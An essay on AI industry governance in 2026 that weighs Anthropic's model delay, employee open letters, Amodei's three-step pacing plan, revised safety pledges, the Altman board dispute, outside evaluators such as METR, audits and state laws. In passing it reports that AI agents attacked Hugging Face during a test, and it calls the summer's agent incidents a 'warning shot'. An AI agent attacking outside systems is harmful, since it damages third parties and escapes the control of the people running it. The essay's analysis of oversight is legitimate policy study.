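Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced the delay, eleven days after it had raised $81 billion on the stock market. Share prices move for many reasons, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay. But Amodei may reasonably have expected a reputation for caution to help a company that sells AI to other businesses. If so, the decision was less of a sacrifice, but it was just as sensible.

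### What the employees asked for

In late July, 1,224 employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories said that society might need a way to gain time as AI speeds up its own development, but that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing down together.

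The letter didn't ask any company to slow down at that point. Peter Wildeford, who heads policy at the AI Policy Network, told Fortune (2026) that many of the signatories he had talked to wanted the option of a pause later, with support from a third party, rather than an immediate one.

An earlier letter probably took more courage to sign. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring them. Six of the thirteen stayed anonymous, The Hill reported. An employee could sign the 2026 letter alongside a thousand colleagues, in a week when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was saying much the same thing. The 2026 signatories may have been just as willing to take a risk as those of 2024, but signing no longer showed whether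 they were.

The second letter shows that many people who build AI have thought about its dangers and are willing to say so. It is weaker evidence of moral motivation, because the signatories asked the government to act and could go back to the same work the next day. Some of the physicists who petitioned in 1945 were in a similar position, but they opposed a particular use of what they had built.

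### Amodei's plan and who would gain from it

Six weeks later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He proposed three steps:

1. Every leading AI company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
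3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and take seriously how hard it is to verify that anyone is complying.

Anthropic committed to the first step of Amodei's three-step plan without waiting for anyone else. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also backed Amodei. But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would do little to reduce the danger that worried Amodei most, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test.

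In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei has a conscience and means what he says, but thinks every proposal in Amodei's plan benefits Anthropic, which was winning the race and would lose least if everyone slowed down. He points out that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay selling shares. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto describes readings of Amodei's essay that range from marketing before the share sale to a plea that doesn't go nearly far enough.

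The fact that Amodei's plan suits Anthropic is weak evidence about his motives, because he would probably propose rules his own company could live with whether he was cynical or sincerely thought its practices were good. Proposals that would hurt Anthropic are more useful evidence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, he called for a law covering risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and the speed of development. It would let regulators block a company from training a model, using it internally or selling it. He also wanted states to stay free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and said that obeying the new law should not protect AI companies from being sued for harm they cause through carelessness.

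A company that only wanted to protect its position would more likely have asked for a single national law and a shield against lawsuits. These proposals are therefore better evidence of good faith than the September essay, which Karpf was judging. But a rich company can afford inspections and lawyers more easily than a small one, and proposing a law carries little risk if Congress is unlikely to pass it.

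### Promises that changed

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised stronger safeguards as its models became more dangerous. The policy sorted safeguards into numbered levels, and Anthropic promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that this promise was no longer in the policy by May 2025, when the company released Claude 4 Opus with level 3 protections because the model might help novices build biological weapons. A spokesperson called the 2023 version outdated and said that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that the policy did list the abilities that would require level 4, but the policy didn't include the detailed warning signs that Anthropic had promised in the original.

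Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

There are respectable reasons to revise such a policy. Nobody in 2023 knew what the models of 2026 would be like, and it is more honest for a company to drop a promise openly than to keep it on paper and break it. The argument about careless rivals may also be correct. But the rivals existed in 2023 as well, and both changes freed Anthropic from something that might have delayed it. A promise to stop is most useful when a company has a lot to lose by stopping, which is also when the people who made the promise have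 the strongest motive to find good reasons for changing it. Their reasons could all be correct even if they looked for them only because they wanted the conclusion.

Anthropic then delayed its next model in November, although the weakened pledge didn't obviously require it to. The delay fits the view that its leaders wanted discretion and used it well. It also fits the new rule, because Anthropic was probably ahead by then and had less to lose by pausing. Without a firm promise, outsiders have to judge each decision separately, and they usually lack the information to do so.

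### The dispute over Altman's candour

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It gave no examples. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave unless he came back. Within five days he was chief executive again, and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving the board.

OpenAI's new board had the law firm WilmerHale investigate Altman's dismissal. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down, that worries about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances had not caused the dismissal, and that his conduct had not made it necessary. OpenAI did not publish the full report. Altman said he had believed that one former director was harming the company, and that he should have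 handled the situation "with more grace and care".

Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had voted to dismiss Altman, testified in 2025 in Musk's lawsuit against the company. He said he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", and that most of his evidence had come from one other executive, Mira Murati. The testimony shows that senior colleagues distrusted Altman, but not that every accusation was true.

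The staff's support for Altman is just as hard to interpret. They may have known him better than the board did and trusted him. But the dismissal also endangered their upcoming chance to sell shares at a high price, and the board had given them no reason to accept that loss. Whatever Altman had or hadn't told the directors, the episode showed that staff and investors could block a dismissal the directors had the legal right to make. Yudkowsky had warned that overseers are useless if the people they oversee can ignore a refusal.

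### Why competition hides character

Most leaders of AI companies say they would slow down if their rivals did. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a consensus among them that no company can risk slowing down alone. Suppose they are right, and two companies must each decide whether to slow down. A company that slows down alone loses 10 units of profit and reduces the danger to the world by 1 unit. If both slow down, each loses 2 units of profit and the danger falls by 10 units. In this example, a leader's concern for the world is the amount of profit she would give up to reduce the danger by 1 unit.

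| Leader's concern | Slows down alone? | Agrees to slow down together? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | No |
| 1 | No | Yes |
| 9 | No | Yes |
| 12 | Yes | Yes |

The leaders with concern levels of 1 and 9 behave identically, although one cares nine times as much as the other. An observer can tell only that both care a little and neither cares enough to sacrifice the company. Endorsing a joint slowdown is therefore weak evidence of good character, and refusing to slow down unilaterally is weak evidence of bad character.

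The leader with a concern of 12 does reveal her concern by slowing down, but she may not stay in charge for long. If slowing down alone is so damaging, her company falls behind, investors replace her, or her best engineers leave for a rival. After a few years, the most advanced companies will mostly be led by people who didn't stop. Competition can produce this result even if the founders of AI companies started out morally better than average.

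A company's conduct is better evidence of how concerned its leader is when the company has a comfortable lead. If the lead reduces what the company loses by slowing down alone from 10 units to 3, a leader with a concern of 9 will slow down and a leader with a concern of 1 won't. This is a reason to give Anthropic's November delay some weight. But outsiders seldom know how big a lead is or how much a company loses by delaying, and companies have reasons to exaggerate both.

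### "Others will build it anyway"

In January 2026 Amodei warned of "real danger" from superhuman AI, which Axios summarised as a risk of civilisation-scale damage. His company kept building more capable models. Many people find this baffling or hypocritical, and he has tried to explain it more carefully than most of his rivals.

In the November essay he writes that he joined the field in 2014 because he thought AI could speed up the search for treatments for diseases, including some that had affected his family. He soon realised that it would also bring serious risks, and wondered whether to work in the field. He decided that the size of the risks depended on the choices of those who built the technology. He thought a careful company could develop better safety methods for others to copy, and could attract the best staff by behaving responsibly, which would force its competitors to behave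 better too. He calls this a "Race to the Top". In his September essay he adds that staying out would either deprive humanity of the benefits or leave AI to authoritarian powers.

His argument, and similar arguments at other companies, need roughly these premises:

1. Somebody will build very powerful AI soon, whether or not we do.
2. The outcome will be safer if a careful developer is at or near the front.
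3. We are more careful than whoever would otherwise be there.
4. By joining the race, we don't speed it up so much that the extra danger outweighs the benefit of our care.

The first premise is plausible for any single company, since several others have the staff and chips to carry on without it, but less plausible for all of them together. If each company carries on because the others will, their decisions make the premise true. Governments reason the same way. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September that America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026), and a Chinese official could say the same about America.

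There is some evidence for the second premise. Other leading companies published their own safety frameworks after Anthropic's, and OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators almost as soon as Anthropic did. Amodei also says he asks new hires who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this but points out that candidates who want a job at Anthropic may say they care about whatever Anthropic is known for. He also thinks even the safest company's standards are woefully inadequate, in which case rivals that copy them will improve but still not be safe.

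People are likely to misjudge the third premise because it flatters them. If the staff at each of five companies believe their own company is the most careful, at least four of the five groups are wrong. The bias blind spot makes it hard for those groups to notice their mistake.

The fourth premise gets the least attention. Suppose that the chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent with a careless company in front and 6 per cent with a careful one. If the careful company's arrival makes everyone hurry and this adds 2 percentage points, the chance is 8 per cent and joining has reduced the risk. If hurrying adds 5 points, the chance rises to 11 per cent and joining has increased it. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, and says that Anthropic has tried for six years to manage this tension and has made many mistakes. Mowshowitz answers that Anthropic's example pulls other companies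 into both a race towards safety and a race towards superhuman AI. Nobody has measured either effect, so the argument's supporters and critics can only guess at the number it depends on.

Even if all four premises are true, they might justify staying slightly ahead of a careless rival, but they don't justify going as fast as possible. Amodei puts the gap between American and Chinese models at about 6 to 12 months, which leaves some room for a six-week delay. He also rejects the idea that the Race to the Top means building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI.

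The argument would convince both a sincere engineer and a self-deceived one. If its premises are true, a sincere engineer who stays out leaves the world in worse hands. A self-deceived engineer can use the argument to regard fascinating, well-paid work as a duty. Like Yudkowsky's young revolutionary, she would use the same words as the sincere engineer and believe them just as firmly. So even if we are certain that an AI leader means the argument, hearing him make it gives us almost no evidence about whether he is sincere or self-deceived.

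Amodei writes that if Anthropic came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, "we would stop". This is a serious commitment, but it depends on what Anthropic's own leaders believe, and a self-deceived leader would be especially unlikely to change his mind. A condition that outsiders could check would be more convincing, such as an agreement to stop training if outside evaluators reported that the company had lost control of a model.

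The existence of careless rivals might explain why a company builds a model, but not why it wants a say in what reviewers publish about the dangers, so the second decision may be more revealing. Reuters reported in October 2026 that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers publish, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The companies feared for their trade secrets, which is a legitimate but convenient worry. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open.

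### Evaluators, auditors and laws

In 2026, companies and governments were discussing more ordinary arrangements than CEV, but these also aimed to make it matter less whether the builders were wise.

*An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that the company had begun to give employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable but couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but they couldn't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can remove confidential details, and METR can publicly object to a removal without revealing what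 was removed.

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that much of the speedup came from AI itself. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it might help other developers move faster. METR also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. That is an improvement, since METR doesn't sell the models, but outsiders have few ways to check METR's work.

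The evaluators' main weakness is that they depend on the company they evaluate. Anthropic chose METR, and Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges, who objects that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in a company they evaluate, but Karpf is more worried about salaries. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he expects that evaluators who sit beside its staff and earn a fifth as much will eventually apply to join them. Evaluators who hope to be hired have a reason to be agreeable, even if they own no shares. Barring evaluators from working at the company for some years afterward would reduce this temptation but make good evaluators harder to find.

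An audit is more formal, because the auditor compares what a company does with a written standard. An auditor can catch a company breaking its own rules without judging whether its leaders are good people. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for rigorous outside assessment of safety and security practices at the leading AI companies. In September, Anthropic and several other companies signed a White House accord pledging to work with external auditors or evaluators.

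But a company audited against its own policy can pass by rewriting the policy. An auditor who checked Anthropic in March 2026 would no longer have been checking for the pause pledge it had dropped in February. Paying clients can also corrupt auditors. Karpf compares voluntary evaluation with the work of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's accounts before Enron collapsed. Amodei had cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent, and Karpf replies that they are there only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines.

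A law could set the standard and stop companies from choosing their own inspectors. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* explains that California and New York already require developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and report on their models' abilities and risks. The company proposed a national law that would also require regular risk reports and independent evaluation. After the summer's incidents, the lead sponsors of three state laws called the agents' behaviour a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). Existing law also lets people sue a company that harms them, which gives even a selfish company a reason to be careful, though nobody could pay compensation for a true catastrophe.

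The main weakness of legislation is that it is slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. A law written for one year's models may miss the dangers of the next year's, and legislators who want to keep up will need advice from people who understand the technology, many of whom work for the AI companies.

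Governments also have to want the law. President Trump rejected Amodei's call to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper Global Times described the call as an attempt to hold China back. A government that sees AI as a contest has much the same reasons to hurry as a company does. If it gained control of a powerful system, it would face the same moral hazard as any other overseer, and no regulator oversees it.
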